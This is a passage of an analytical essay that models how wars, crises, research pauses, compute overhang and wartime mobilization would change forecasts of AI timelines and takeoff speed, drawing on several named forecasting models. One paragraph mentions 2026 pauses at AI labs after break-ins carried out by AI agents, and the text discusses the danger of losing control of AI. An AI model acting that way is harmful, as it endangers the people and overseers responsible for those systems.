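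In an online discussion of the essay, a critic asked why losing TSMC should make transformative AGI infeasible, when Samsung seemed only about one generation behind and had recently been making Nvidia's leading chips. The two forecasters answered that they had assumed only a delay. They expected it to take a handful of years for Nvidia to bid for Samsung's capacity, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and solve the early production problems, while new factories were built to meet demand from TSMC's other customers. If AGI was likely to come in the last five or ten years before 2043, they said, a delay of a few years might have a 50–50 chance of pushing it past the deadline. The critic agreed that this followed if most of the probability lay in those final years.

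The agreement depends on an assumption about the baseline, and the ten-run formula shows how much. A 40% chance of war over twenty years is a rate of 2.6% a year. Suppose there is at most one war and it delays AI by five years. If AI would otherwise arrive between years 15 and 20, with all dates equally likely, any war before its due date makes it miss a 20-year deadline, so the chance of meeting the deadline is 64% of the baseline. If the due date is equally likely to be any time in the twenty years, only the last quarter of the runs can miss the deadline because of a war, and the figure is 91%. If AI is due within the first ten years, the figure is 100%, because even the latest run arrives by year 15.

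The war is the same in all three calculations. A five-year delay produces the essay's factor of 70% only if about five-sixths of the on-time arrivals fall in the last five years. That is consistent with the views of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expected transformative AGI, if it came within twenty years, to come at the end of that period. They advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the chances of derailment substantially.

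Their estimates for 2100 support the same conclusion. The joint factor rises from 38% to 72% when the deadline is extended by 57 years, even though wars, pandemics and depressions have far more time to happen. They say this is because AI development could stop for decades and still succeed before 2100. In the ten-run example, the factor G(t)/F(t) also moves in both directions, from 92% in year 2 down to 87% in year 7 and up to 95% in year 20.

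Another critic argued that the essay didn't make clear what its derailment factors were conditional on. If the technical steps are complete only just before 2043, a war has hardly any time to derail AI afterwards, so a 62% chance of derailment looks far too high. The two forecasters replied that derailments happen before the steps are complete, in worlds that would otherwise have met the deadline. This definition is sensible and matches the pairing of each run with a copy that has no shocks. But the critic pointed out that the essay's estimates of the risks of war and engineered pandemics are higher because they assume AGI already exists. A simulation would have to apply those higher risks only after AGI arrives, not throughout the twenty years.

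The same critic's objection to the Taiwan estimate seems stronger. One of the essay's technical steps is a massive expansion of chip production, and Taiwan would probably matter much less than it does now in a world that had achieved this. The forecasters conceded that their estimate might rely too much on where factories are now. The critic also thought heavy regulation was less likely in worlds where algorithms and hardware had advanced so far, since regulation would have slowed both. That argument is weaker under the forecasters' definition, because a run can be on track without regulation and still face regulation later.

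Multiplying the five factors also wrongly assumes that each shock either does no harm or is enough by itself to make a run miss the deadline, which ignores that delays add up. If a run has four years to spare, a three-year delay from a war or a two-year delay from a depression would leave it on time, but the two together would make it late.

Finally, the critic complained that the essay included events that could delay AI past the deadline but none that could speed it up, such as an international race or an investment boom. Adding three such events with a 5% chance each raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%, and with a 1% chance each it is around 3%. The forecasters called the addition very reasonable. But the critic admitted that worlds not on track would often miss 2043 by decades, and a 5% chance of recovering that much time may be generous. Accelerations affect runs due shortly after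 the deadline, rather than the runs due shortly before it that delays affect.

Even with these corrections, the factor of 38% would be unsuitable for other forecasts. Applied to Lifland's August forecast, it would cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 50% to 19%. Given the floor on early dates, delays could lower the chance that far only if shocks began at a rate of more than 28% a year. The essay's 62% chance of derailment, spread evenly over twenty years, corresponds to a rate of 4.9% a year. At that rate, Lifland's figure would remain at 42% or more, even if every derailment were permanent. A modeller who shares the essay's view of war should instead apply its 2.6% yearly rate and a delay of several years to the new baseline.

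## How shocks during takeoff change the odds of a fast or slow one

How shocks affect the length of takeoff depends on what causes the shocks. If wars and crises begin at a steady rate per year, few are likely to begin during a short takeoff, so shocks mostly lengthen takeoffs that were already slow. But if rivals attack or governments intervene because AI is becoming more capable, they have the same reasons to act in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, so a fast takeoff may be just as likely to be delayed.

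### Published odds for the length of takeoff

With Eli Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model of December 2025 gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to ASI in under one year and a 43% chance in under three years. After adjusting these results by hand, Lifland put the odds at 30% and 60%.

Research taste explains much of the spread. In 38% of the runs, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's research speed-up come faster than the last. With median parameters, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. Lifland raised the three-year figure by 17 points mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy.

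In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled a median of two years from the Automated Coder to ASI, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. He recalled a median of about 1.25 years from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which comes before ASI, even though his median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart.

The most recent figures, the medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years given earlier, cover only the stretch to TED-AI. Gan (2026) took them from the AI Futures Model's website on 25 October 2026 for *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The November update gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If no Automated Coder existed when Lifland and colleagues published that update, TED-AI can arrive before 2028 only if takeoff to TED-AI lasts less than 14 months. The chance of a takeoff that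 short must then be at least 35–65%, which fits the October medians.

The December odds for ASI are older and may need correcting. The simulated training runs that the AI Futures Project added in August made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which has the opposite effect. The December odds are still a useful example because they give exact probabilities for two durations.

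### Applying the floor to durations

The floor on the probability of arrival by time t, e^(−λt)F(t), also applies to takeoff durations if t counts the time since the Automated Coder arrived. As with dates, the floor for three years is tighter if it accounts for the fact that takeoffs ending within one year are exposed to shocks for less time.

| Forecast from the Automated Coder to ASI | Without shocks | Floor at 5% a year | Tighter floor |
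|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year, model | 26% | 24.7% | – |
| Under 3 years, model | 43% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Under 1 year, Lifland's own odds | 30% | 28.5% | – |
| Under 3 years, Lifland's own odds | 60% | 51.6% | 54.4% |

Shocks can therefore reduce the chance of a takeoff of under one year by at most 1.5 percentage points. The chance of a shock during a ten-year takeoff is 39%. For the October forecasts to TED-AI, the chance of a shock is 4–7% during a takeoff of median length and 16–54% during one at the 90th percentile.

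This example shows how shocks delay takeoffs of different lengths, using ten equally likely takeoffs that last 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 4.5, 8, 15 and 30 years. The durations are invented, but they match Lifland's own odds and the median and 80th percentile he recalled. Each shock is assumed to stop both research and compute growth for three years, which is a severe case, and no new shock begins during a halt.

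At a shock rate of 5% a year, the chance of a takeoff lasting under one year falls from 30% to 29.1%, and of one lasting under three years from 60% to 56.5%. The chance of a takeoff lasting more than ten years rises from 20% to 23.5%. The average length rises from 6.5 to 7.4 years, but the three slowest takeoffs account for 82% of the added time and the three fastest for 3%.

This also means that someone looking back on a slow takeoff could easily conclude, wrongly, that a shock made it slow. In this example, at least one shock occurs in 70% of the takeoffs that last more than ten years, but only 15% of them would have finished within ten years without shocks. Most slow takeoffs include a war or crisis because they last long enough for one to occur.

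Slow takeoffs may also lose more time to each shock. A company whose progress comes from better research taste can continue with the chips it has, but one that needs more compute stalls when deliveries stop. A war that destroyed chip factories would undermine Lifland's 17-point adjustment, since AI couldn't speed up production at those factories.

### Risk per year and risk per step of capability

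All these results assume that risk accrues per year. Gan's takeoff model, which concerns the danger of losing control of AI, includes two kinds of risk. State hazard accrues each month that a system of a given capability is in use, while step hazard accrues with each gain in capability. The same distinction applies to wars and government interventions.

Suppose each small gain in capability dF carries a risk k(F)dF of provoking a shock. The risk per month is then k(F) multiplied by the speed of progress, dF/dt. Adding it up over the whole takeoff gives

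∫ k(F) (dF/dt) dt = ∫ k(F) dF = κ.

The time cancels, so the total κ is the same for every takeoff. A project that moves twice as fast faces twice the monthly risk for half as many months. If shocks of both kinds can occur, a takeoff that would last T years avoids them all with probability

e^(−λT − κ).

With κ = 0.2 and no other risk, 18% of takeoffs encounter a shock, whatever their speed. The model's 26% chance of a takeoff of under one year can fall as low as 21.3%, and its 43% chance of one under three years as low as 35.2%. Adding the ordinary risk of 5% a year lowers the minimum for under one year to 20.2%. The value 0.2 is illustrative and equals the risk from four years at 5% a year. The table compares the two kinds of risk when each shock again stops everything for three years.

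| Takeoff without shocks | Chance of a shock, 5% a year | Chance of a shock, κ = 0.2 | Average delay, 5% a year | Average delay, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5% | 18% | 1 month | 7 months |
| 1 year | 4.9% | 18% | 2 months | 7 months |
| 3 years | 14% | 18% | 5 months | 7 months |
| 10 years | 39% | 18% | 18 months | 7 months |

A seven-month average delay more than doubles the length of a six-month takeoff but adds only 6% to a ten-year one. In the ten invented takeoffs, a risk per step with κ = 0.2 cuts the chance of finishing within one year from 30% to 24.6% and within three years from 60% to 49.1%. The chance of taking more than ten years rises only to 22.0%. Compared with a risk of 5% a year, the risk per step lowers the odds of a fast takeoff much more and raises the odds of a very slow one less.

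In Gan's paper on development deadlines, step hazard stops when capability research pauses, but state hazard continues. If the risk of war likewise continued, at 5% a year, during a three-year halt, there would be a 14% chance of another war beginning before research resumed. If only gains in capability provoked wars, there would be no such risk during the halt.

### Would greater capability provoke an attack or a ban?

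Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the arrival of AGI would substantially raise the odds of war. In their example, Russia sees the United States invent AGI and fears losing its export markets, military power and standing in the world. They expect the odds of regulation to rise even more, as people fear for their jobs and governments worry about national security. They support both claims with plausible motives instead of data.

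Even if they are right about war, the risk could still depend on how many years takeoff lasts. Suppose tension over AI triples the rate of war from 5% to 15% a year throughout takeoff. A one-year takeoff then has a 14% chance of meeting a war and a ten-year takeoff a 78% chance, so a fast takeoff avoids more risk than it would at the lower rate. Speed stops reducing the risk only if particular advances provoke the attack, for example because a rival fears that the next system will put it permanently behind.

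International security experts disagree about which danger is greater, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents both views. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Her argument supports modelling the risk as a rate per year, although part of the period she describes may come before the Automated Coder.

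Miles Brundage considers the speed of the race dangerous because competition encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The fear of a first strike fits a model in which each step of the takeoff carries its own risk. But if haste makes accidents more likely at every step, the total risk could be higher in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. For example, if the cumulative hazard is 0.2 for a one-year takeoff and doubles whenever the takeoff time halves, a six-month takeoff has a 33% chance of meeting a shock.

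The collection by Kreps and colleagues also includes a strong argument by James Fearon against expecting large preventive wars. He argues that AGI wouldn't let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or block its missiles. A country with AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have less to fear from falling behind. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that what leaders believe matters more than what is technically possible. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail. It could also choose sabotage or a cyberattack, which would be harder to trace and punish than an open attack. That makes small interruptions more plausible than a war between great powers, so κ should probably be lower for major wars than for sabotage.

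The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic offer some evidence about smaller shocks. They followed break-ins that less capable agents couldn't have carried out. That suggests a risk per step, although running many agents for longer also creates more chances for an incident. Government action has so far been weaker. As Gan points out, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. Rising capability got the government's attention but didn't lead it to stop research.

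Reactions also take time, which restores some of a fast takeoff's protection. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger in his 18-month takeoff comes in the second half of the distance to TED-AI, which takes only the last three months. Suppose the risk of provoking a rival followed the same pattern and an attack took three months to prepare. Only provocations in the first 15 months could then interrupt takeoff. The effective total would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and the chance of a shock from 18% to 5%. A takeoff that took years to cover the same distance would escape much less of the risk. But leaders who act on what they expect a rival to build next could strike before the advance happens, and then the delay would offer no protection.

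For most shocks, a risk per year seems the better default. The timing of natural pandemics and most financial crises doesn't depend on AI milestones, and the timing of a war over Taiwan might not either. Government pauses and sabotage of AI projects are more likely to be responses to capability, so a modeller should give them a risk per step and test several reaction times. Using only a yearly rate for every shock would make fast takeoffs look less exposed to shocks than the arguments justify.

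### Calendar time and active research time

The conclusion about a shock's effect can also reverse if duration is measured in active research time instead of calendar time. A complete stop in research leaves active time unchanged, so if every shock is a complete stop, the model's 26% and 43% figures stay the same however many shocks occur.

If compute keeps growing while research is paused, active time gets shorter. The earlier results from Gan's model for an 18-month takeoff to TED-AI give these durations:

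| Shock lasting 12 months | Calendar duration | Active research time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Research pause at the start, compute grows | 23.2 months | 11.2 months |
| Research pause in month 12, compute grows | 27.3 months | 15.3 months |
| Everything stops | 30.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Compute stops growing at the start, research continues | 25.1 months | 25.1 months |

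A pause at the start makes takeoff five months longer on the calendar but almost seven months shorter in active time, which excludes the pause. A forecaster who defined a fast takeoff as one lasting under a year would count this run as fast only when using active time. A cut in chip supply makes takeoff longer by both measures because research never stops.

Calendar time is the better measure of how long governments and safety researchers have to prepare, since they can keep working during a pause. Gan's model assumes that safety research continues, and that one year of it at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Active time is the better measure of how abruptly AI improves while research is under way. A company that resumes with four times the compute may need fewer months for the same advance, which gives people less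 time to react to each new system. Forecasters should say which measure they use when they give odds of a fast takeoff.

### How a threshold can mislead

The chance of a "fast" takeoff, defined as one lasting less than a year, misses most of the effect of shocks. In the ten invented takeoffs, shocks at 5% a year add almost a year to the average duration but reduce the chance of a fast takeoff by less than one percentage point. That chance doesn't change when shocks lengthen a takeoff from ten years to thirteen, or from four months to ten, although in the second case people would have two and a half times as long to respond.

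A threshold can also exaggerate a tiny delay if many runs finish just before it. This can happen with Halstead's runs because he limits takeoff to at most two years in a quarter of them. If 40% of runs would otherwise take longer than two years, the limit makes a quarter of those, or 10% of all runs, finish at exactly two years. A one-week halt in every run would then cut the chance of finishing within two years from 70% to about 60%. If durations were instead spread smoothly, with 10% of runs finishing in each year around the threshold, the same halt would cut the chance by only 0.2 percentage points.

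The modeller can detect this by moving the threshold slightly. In the example with Halstead's limits, the one-week halt lowers the chance of finishing within two years by ten percentage points but barely changes the chance of finishing within 25 months.

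## When a delay before takeoff makes takeoff shorter

A pause in AI research can delay the start of takeoff and make takeoff shorter. If companies stop research just before reaching the Automated Coder while chip factories keep running, they resume with more compute than they would otherwise have had at that level of capability. They get through each later stage faster, so less time passes between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, though TED-AI still arrives later than it would have without the pause.

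A compute overhang is compute that accumulates while research is held back and speeds up research once it resumes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the World Wide Web spread rapidly for a similar reason. Many homes and offices already had computers and modems when the web appeared, so people could start using it at once.

### How much shorter takeoff becomes

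In Gan's takeoff model, where research capacity grows at a rate γ, an 18-month takeoff to TED-AI requires (e^(18γ) − 1)/γ units of accumulated capacity. Suppose that research stops for d months just before the Automated Coder while compute keeps growing. Takeoff then begins with a capacity of e^(γd) instead of 1, and in T months the project accumulates e^(γd)(e^(γT) − 1)/γ units. TED-AI still requires the same total, so

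e^(γd)(e^(γT) − 1) = e^(18γ) − 1.

Solving for T gives the duration of takeoff after the pause:

T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(18γ) − 1)e^(−γd)].

A 12-month pause doubles research capacity and cuts takeoff from 18 months to 11.2. A 24-month pause quadruples it and cuts takeoff to 6.5 months. Gan derives the same formula in the paper on international agreements. There it gives the time a secret project would need to complete takeoff if the project began d months into a pause between equal rivals.

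These figures depend on how strongly research speed responds to extra compute. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, takeoff after a 12-month pause would last 8.8 months. If it rose only with the fourth root of compute, takeoff would last 13.6 months. The formula becomes less believable for long pauses, since training runs and experiments take some time no matter how many chips a company has. Halstead set a six-month minimum in some of his simulated runs, which would override the formula for pauses longer than about 26 months.

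Pauses of this kind can make a fast takeoff much more likely. With the same growth in capacity, a 12-month pause shortens every takeoff that would have lasted between 12 and 19 months to less than a year. A modeller who moved the Automated Coder a year later but kept the original takeoff duration would miss this effect, and would also forecast a 12-month delay to TED-AI instead of a 5.2-month one.

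### How the choice of start line reverses the result

The same pause makes takeoff longer if it begins just after the Automated Coder instead of just before it. The table compares the two, with compute growing as usual throughout:

| Length of pause | Compute when research resumes | Takeoff if the pause comes just before the Automated Coder | Takeoff if it comes just after | Delay to TED-AI in both cases |
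|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.0 months | 18.0 months | – |
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 20.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 23.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 21.6 months |

In both cases, companies do 11.2 months of research after the 12-month pause, so TED-AI arrives 23.2 months after the Automated Coder was originally due. The cases differ only in whether the pause counts as part of takeoff.

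This could cause confusion because nobody will be able to pinpoint the day the Automated Coder arrives, and people inside a company might disagree for months about whether it has reached the milestone. Two forecasters could agree about every event and still report takeoffs of 11.2 and 23.2 months. They can avoid this by reporting the dates of both milestones and the active research time along with the duration.

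If the pause comes well before the Automated Coder, companies make up some of the lost time before takeoff begins. The formula still works if d is the delay to the Automated Coder instead of the length of the pause. For example, if a 12-month pause begins a year before the Automated Coder is due, the Automated Coder arrives 7.0 months late and takeoff lasts 13.8 months. This assumes that Gan's equation also describes research before the Automated Coder.

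### Testing other shocks

Whether a shock shortens takeoff depends on how much research capacity companies have at each level of capability, not on how late they reach it. The duration of takeoff is

∫ dF / [φ(F) C(F)],

where φ(F) is AI's help with research at capability F and C(F) is research capacity when the project gets there. If a shock before takeoff leaves C(F) higher at every level from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, takeoff is shorter. If C(F) is lower at every level, takeoff is longer. When it is higher at some levels and lower at others, the modeller has to calculate the total. A pause during takeoff adds time at one level with no research at all, which is why the pause just after the Automated Coder makes takeoff longer.

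Here is the result for several shocks before takeoff:

| Shock | Delay to the Automated Coder | Research capacity at that milestone, compared with no shock | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month research pause, chip production intact | 12.0 months | 2.00 times | 11.2 months |
| Same pause, but compute doubles once a year from then on | 12.0 months | 1.41 times | 17.3 months |
| Same pause, no compute growth during it, then doubling once a year | 12.0 months | 1.00 times | 22.5 months |
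| No new compute for 12 months, research continues | 4.6 months | 0.65 times | 23.1 months |
| Only the leading company pauses; an equally equipped rival was due two months later | 2.0 months | 1.12 times | 16.7 months |

If the pause discourages investors, compute grows more slowly and much of the shortening disappears. In the second row, companies begin takeoff with 41% more research capacity than they would have had without the pause but end it with 18% less, and these effects nearly cancel. In the third row, investors stop funding any growth until research resumes and remain cautious afterwards, so takeoff becomes longer.

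Unlike a research pause, a loss of chip supply makes takeoff longer. In the fourth row, deliveries stop a year before the Automated Coder is due and resume a year later. Researchers still reach the Automated Coder by improving their software, but they do so 4.6 months late and with only 65% of the capacity they would otherwise have had. Takeoff therefore starts later and proceeds more slowly. A war that also destroyed existing chips would lengthen it further.

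A permanent restriction on research can also delay the Automated Coder without shortening takeoff. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and notes that starting such rules earlier delays the Automated Coder but lengthens takeoff less. Gan's equation gives the same pattern. In the earlier example, rules that cut capability research to 7.7% of compute from the Automated Coder onwards gave a 30-month takeoff. If the rules begin a year earlier, the Automated Coder arrives 9.9 months late and takeoff lasts 22.3 months. Takeoff is still longer than 18 months because the continuing restriction outweighs the extra compute.

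When only some developers pause, the result depends on who reaches the milestones first. A close competitor with as much compute leaves little time for an overhang to build, as in the last row. A weaker competitor can slow down when the leader pauses, because it learns from the leader's work. In Gan's agreement model, a follower country is six months behind the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, with the rest coming from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

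After overtaking a paused leader, the follower has to rely on its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same date and capability. If the leader stops just short of the Automated Coder and waits three years, the follower reaches that milestone first, in month 12, but the leader still reaches TED-AI first, in month 39.6. The time between the world's first Automated Coder and its first TED-AI is 27.6 months, even though the leader takes only 3.6 months to reach TED-AI after resuming. A real leader would probably resume much earlier once it had lost its lead. The example shows why a simulation of a partial pause needs to track each developer separately.

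### The dispute over compute overhang

People have long used overhang as an argument against pausing AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) listed a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the risk from AI. Critics made the argument again in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That pause would probably have barely affected takeoff. If Gan's equation held that far back, a six-month pause four years before the Automated Coder would delay the coder's arrival by about two weeks and shorten takeoff by about nine days.

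The current dispute concerns longer pauses closer to takeoff. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of compute not being used for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, this "dry tinder", as the project calls it, could cause a very fast takeoff. The project is less worried about rules within one country because it expects those to gain at most a year or so before China catches up, unless China restricts its own companies too, whereas an international agreement could last for years or even decades.

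The group supports such an agreement anyway in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Gan summarises the plan, the United States and China pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Any overhang from those five years would shorten the last step of takeoff, from TED-AI to ASI. But the whole takeoff, from the Automated Coder to ASI, would be long because it would include the pause. Reporting only the total length would therefore hide the danger that worries the group.

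Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) argues that the harm from an overhang depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If AI was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster takeoff could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented AI from rapidly improving itself, the overhang could create a fast takeoff that wouldn't otherwise have happened. With 60 months in place of 18, the duration formula shortens a five-year takeoff to just under one year after a five-year pause. This assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, a thousandfold increase over the pause.

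Software can also accumulate during a delay. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under Plan A companies could still research new algorithms, but would have to publish them and wait for a decision on which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could use all the banned techniques almost immediately. Suppose that, after a 12-month pause, these techniques immediately took AI 29% of the way from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which is as far as it gets in the first year of Gan's full-speed takeoff. The remaining distance would take six months, compared with 11.2 months for the whole takeoff without the banned techniques. The essay also raises the concern that more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and software to start a fast takeoff of their own.

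As Gan notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also lists compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. He is concerned partly that society would miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems before much stronger ones arrived. But his list also includes a recession caused by the pause. A recession would probably reduce spending on chips, which would tend to leave a smaller overhang.

The main weakness of the overhang argument is that it assumes someone keeps paying for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces the investment boom to the users and revenue that AI companies gained after ChatGPT. According to the paper, OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their share of the world's AI compute in the next few years, but further growth would then require an economic transformation. Such a transformation seems less likely if a pause prevents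 AI from improving.

Investors would also have opportunities to stop. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that they may prefer to increase compute tenfold at a time and check the returns before continuing. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A one-year pause might therefore end before investors next decide whether to continue, while a five-year pause would include about three such decisions.

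AI companies could still earn money during a pause, however. The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The revenue would make the pause more affordable, but it would also give companies a reason to keep buying chips. The group acknowledges that people could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and that companies might generate training data in advance. Both would help companies move faster when training resumed.

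Compute could plausibly keep growing at close to its usual rate during a one-year pause, because companies will already have ordered many of the chips and data centres. The thousandfold increase in the example above seems much less plausible for a five-year pause. A modeller should therefore make compute growth during a pause depend on how long the pause lasts and whether companies can keep selling AI services.

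Governments could also limit compute itself. *AI breakout time* (2026) lists a cap on the number of AI chips that any one entity may hold as one option for an enforceable pause. In Gan's model, takeoff would still last 18 months if a cap kept total compute constant and growth then resumed at its old rate. But if chip factories kept producing for a stockpile, or could quickly make up for lost production, the overhang would remain as stored chips or spare factory capacity.

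The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which both sides would lose compute if the agreement broke down. After a two-year pause with unrestricted compute growth, companies would have 16 times as much compute, so fifteen sixteenths of it would have to be destroyed to restore an 18-month takeoff. Destroying half would lengthen takeoff only from 6.5 months to 8.6.

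A shorter takeoff may be less dangerous in some respects. In Gan's analysis, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing during it, because the company waits with a relatively safe system and then spends less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause after month 12.8 raises the risk because the company is by then waiting with a more dangerous system. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that an advance made twice as fast is no more dangerous in total. People who worry about an overhang can reasonably reject this, since faster progress gives developers less time to notice problems.

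### How growing compute weakens an agreement

Compute that accumulates during a pause can also make the pause more likely to end. In Gan's agreement model, both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But if the follower secretly resumes, it can use all the compute it has acquired since the pause began. The later it breaks the agreement, the faster it catches up with the paused leader:

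| Months of compliance before the follower resumes | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Catch-up time falls by about half in two years, less than the fall of almost two thirds given by the formula for a whole takeoff, because extra compute speeds up the follower's own research but not its learning from the leader. A follower with the same six-month lag that relied entirely on its own research would need 6.0 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 1.7 months two years later.

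The leader has to detect the violation and respond before the follower catches up. The less time the leader has, the more intensive monitoring must be to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the two countries are willing to pay after month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain the agreement until month 31.8. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, they can sustain it only until month 10.9.

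These dates depend on the values that Gan chose for how much each country cares about survival and control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those choices, so the dates aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The example also treats a temporary lead for the follower as decisive, even though the leader would still reach TED-AI first in the same calibration. The fall in catch-up time is better supported than any date of collapse, because it depends only on compute growing while capability stays fixed.

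A simulation that assumes a constant yearly chance of an agreement collapsing is therefore probably wrong. Unless monitoring improves or the countries come to value the agreement more, the chance should rise as compute accumulates, which makes collapse more likely when takeoff would be fastest. If an agreement collapsed in month 18.9 after stopping research just before the Automated Coder, takeoff to TED-AI would last about 8.3 months. If the agreement had also kept compute constant and neither country had hidden chips, catch-up time would stay at 12 months and takeoff at 18.

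## When war or crisis speeds takeoff up

A pause can shorten takeoff by letting compute pile up. A war can shorten it more directly if a government responds by putting more chips, money and people into one AI project than any company would have had. But the war would probably also cut off new chips, so it shortens takeoff only if the mobilization adds more research capacity than the war removes.

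### What mobilization adds

The largest gain would probably come from pooling compute. Rival companies now split the available chips and repeat much of each other's work, and a government could combine their data centres into a single project. In Gan's takeoff model, four times the compute doubles research capacity, and the project still has to accumulate 31.7 units to reach TED-AI:

2(e^(γT) − 1)/γ = 31.7, which gives T ≈ 11.2 months instead of 18.

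A 12-month pause just before the Automated Coder shortens takeoff by the same amount, but pooling doesn't cost a year of waiting.

A government could also change what the chips are used for. At full speed, Gan's company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Moving the customers' 45% to capability research raises the research share to 95%, multiplies capacity by √1.9 ≈ 1.38 and cuts takeoff to 14.6 months. The company would then have no revenue from customers, so the government would have to pay its bills.

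A government that feared losing a war might also speed up AI research by spending far more on it than investors would. In an online discussion of the essay on transformative AGI by 2043, one of its authors argued that the research is limited by how much companies are willing to spend, not by a shortage of clever people, since companies could hire many more and choose not to. Government money would help little, though, if there were no chips to buy.

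Faster permits for data centres and power plants would make compute grow faster. If compute doubled every four months instead of every six, takeoff would last 15.2 months. But data centres take time to build, and if the faster growth began only after a year, takeoff would last 17.6 months, barely shorter than without the speedup.

Dropping safety work saves little time in this model. Giving capability research the last 5% of compute shortens the 14.6-month takeoff by only about a week, while safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed. Safety checks can cause longer delays when companies hold up training runs for them, but the 18-month baseline assumes no company does this. A war that made governments unwilling to impose pauses would therefore remove delays the modeller had added, but would not shorten takeoff to less than 18 months. The simulation can represent this by lowering the rate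 of pauses after a war begins.

### What a war takes away

The same model can include the loss of new chips. The table assumes that every change happens at the start of takeoff and that research continues throughout.

| Change at the start of takeoff | Compute keeps growing | Compute growth stops for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No mobilization | 18.0 months | 25.1 months |
| Research share rises to 95% | 14.6 months | 20.5 months |
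| Project pools four times the compute | 11.2 months | 15.5 months |
| Both | 8.8 months | 11.5 months |

Fourfold pooling more than makes up for a year without new chips, while a larger research share alone does not. To find the break-even point, let pooling multiply compute by P, and therefore capacity by √P. If takeoff is still to end in month 18, the project has twelve months without growth and six months with it, so

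√P × [12 + (e^(6γ) − 1)/γ] = 31.7.

The bracket is 19.2, so √P is 1.65 and P is about 2.7. Gan's scenario has three frontier companies. If they were equally large, combining two would give a takeoff of 20.1 months, and combining all three would shorten it to 17.4 months.

The break-even point hardly depends on how strongly research responds to compute, because the pooled chips and the missing ones affect research in the same way. It is 2.6 times the compute if research speed rises with the fourth root of compute, and 2.9 times if it rises in proportion. Compute growth matters more. If compute normally doubled once a year, 1.6 times the compute would offset a year without growth, because less would be lost. Even if compute never grew again, 3.1 times would be enough, since an 18-month takeoff ends before most of the missing chips would have arrived.

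These calculations leave out other ways the war could slow AI research. The armed forces might move AI researchers to weapons projects. This would do more damage early in takeoff, when people still choose the research directions, than later, when AI does more of the research. Secrecy could also prevent teams from learning from each other's results and from work published abroad.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), American AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and China has almost certainly penetrated every leading laboratory. Pooling could make the problem worse, because one enormous data centre is an easier target than several smaller ones. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests hardening and concealing AI facilities so that attacks look unlikely to succeed.

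Nobody has measured how much these problems would slow research, but we can calculate from the model what slowdown would cancel the benefit of mobilization. With four times the compute and a year without growth, a 17% loss of research speed brings takeoff back to 18 months. If the project also devotes 95% of its compute to capability research, it would take a 40% loss to do the same. Destroying half of the pooled chips has the same effect as pooling only twice the compute, so takeoff would last 20.1 months.

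### Why the earliest dates can't move forward much

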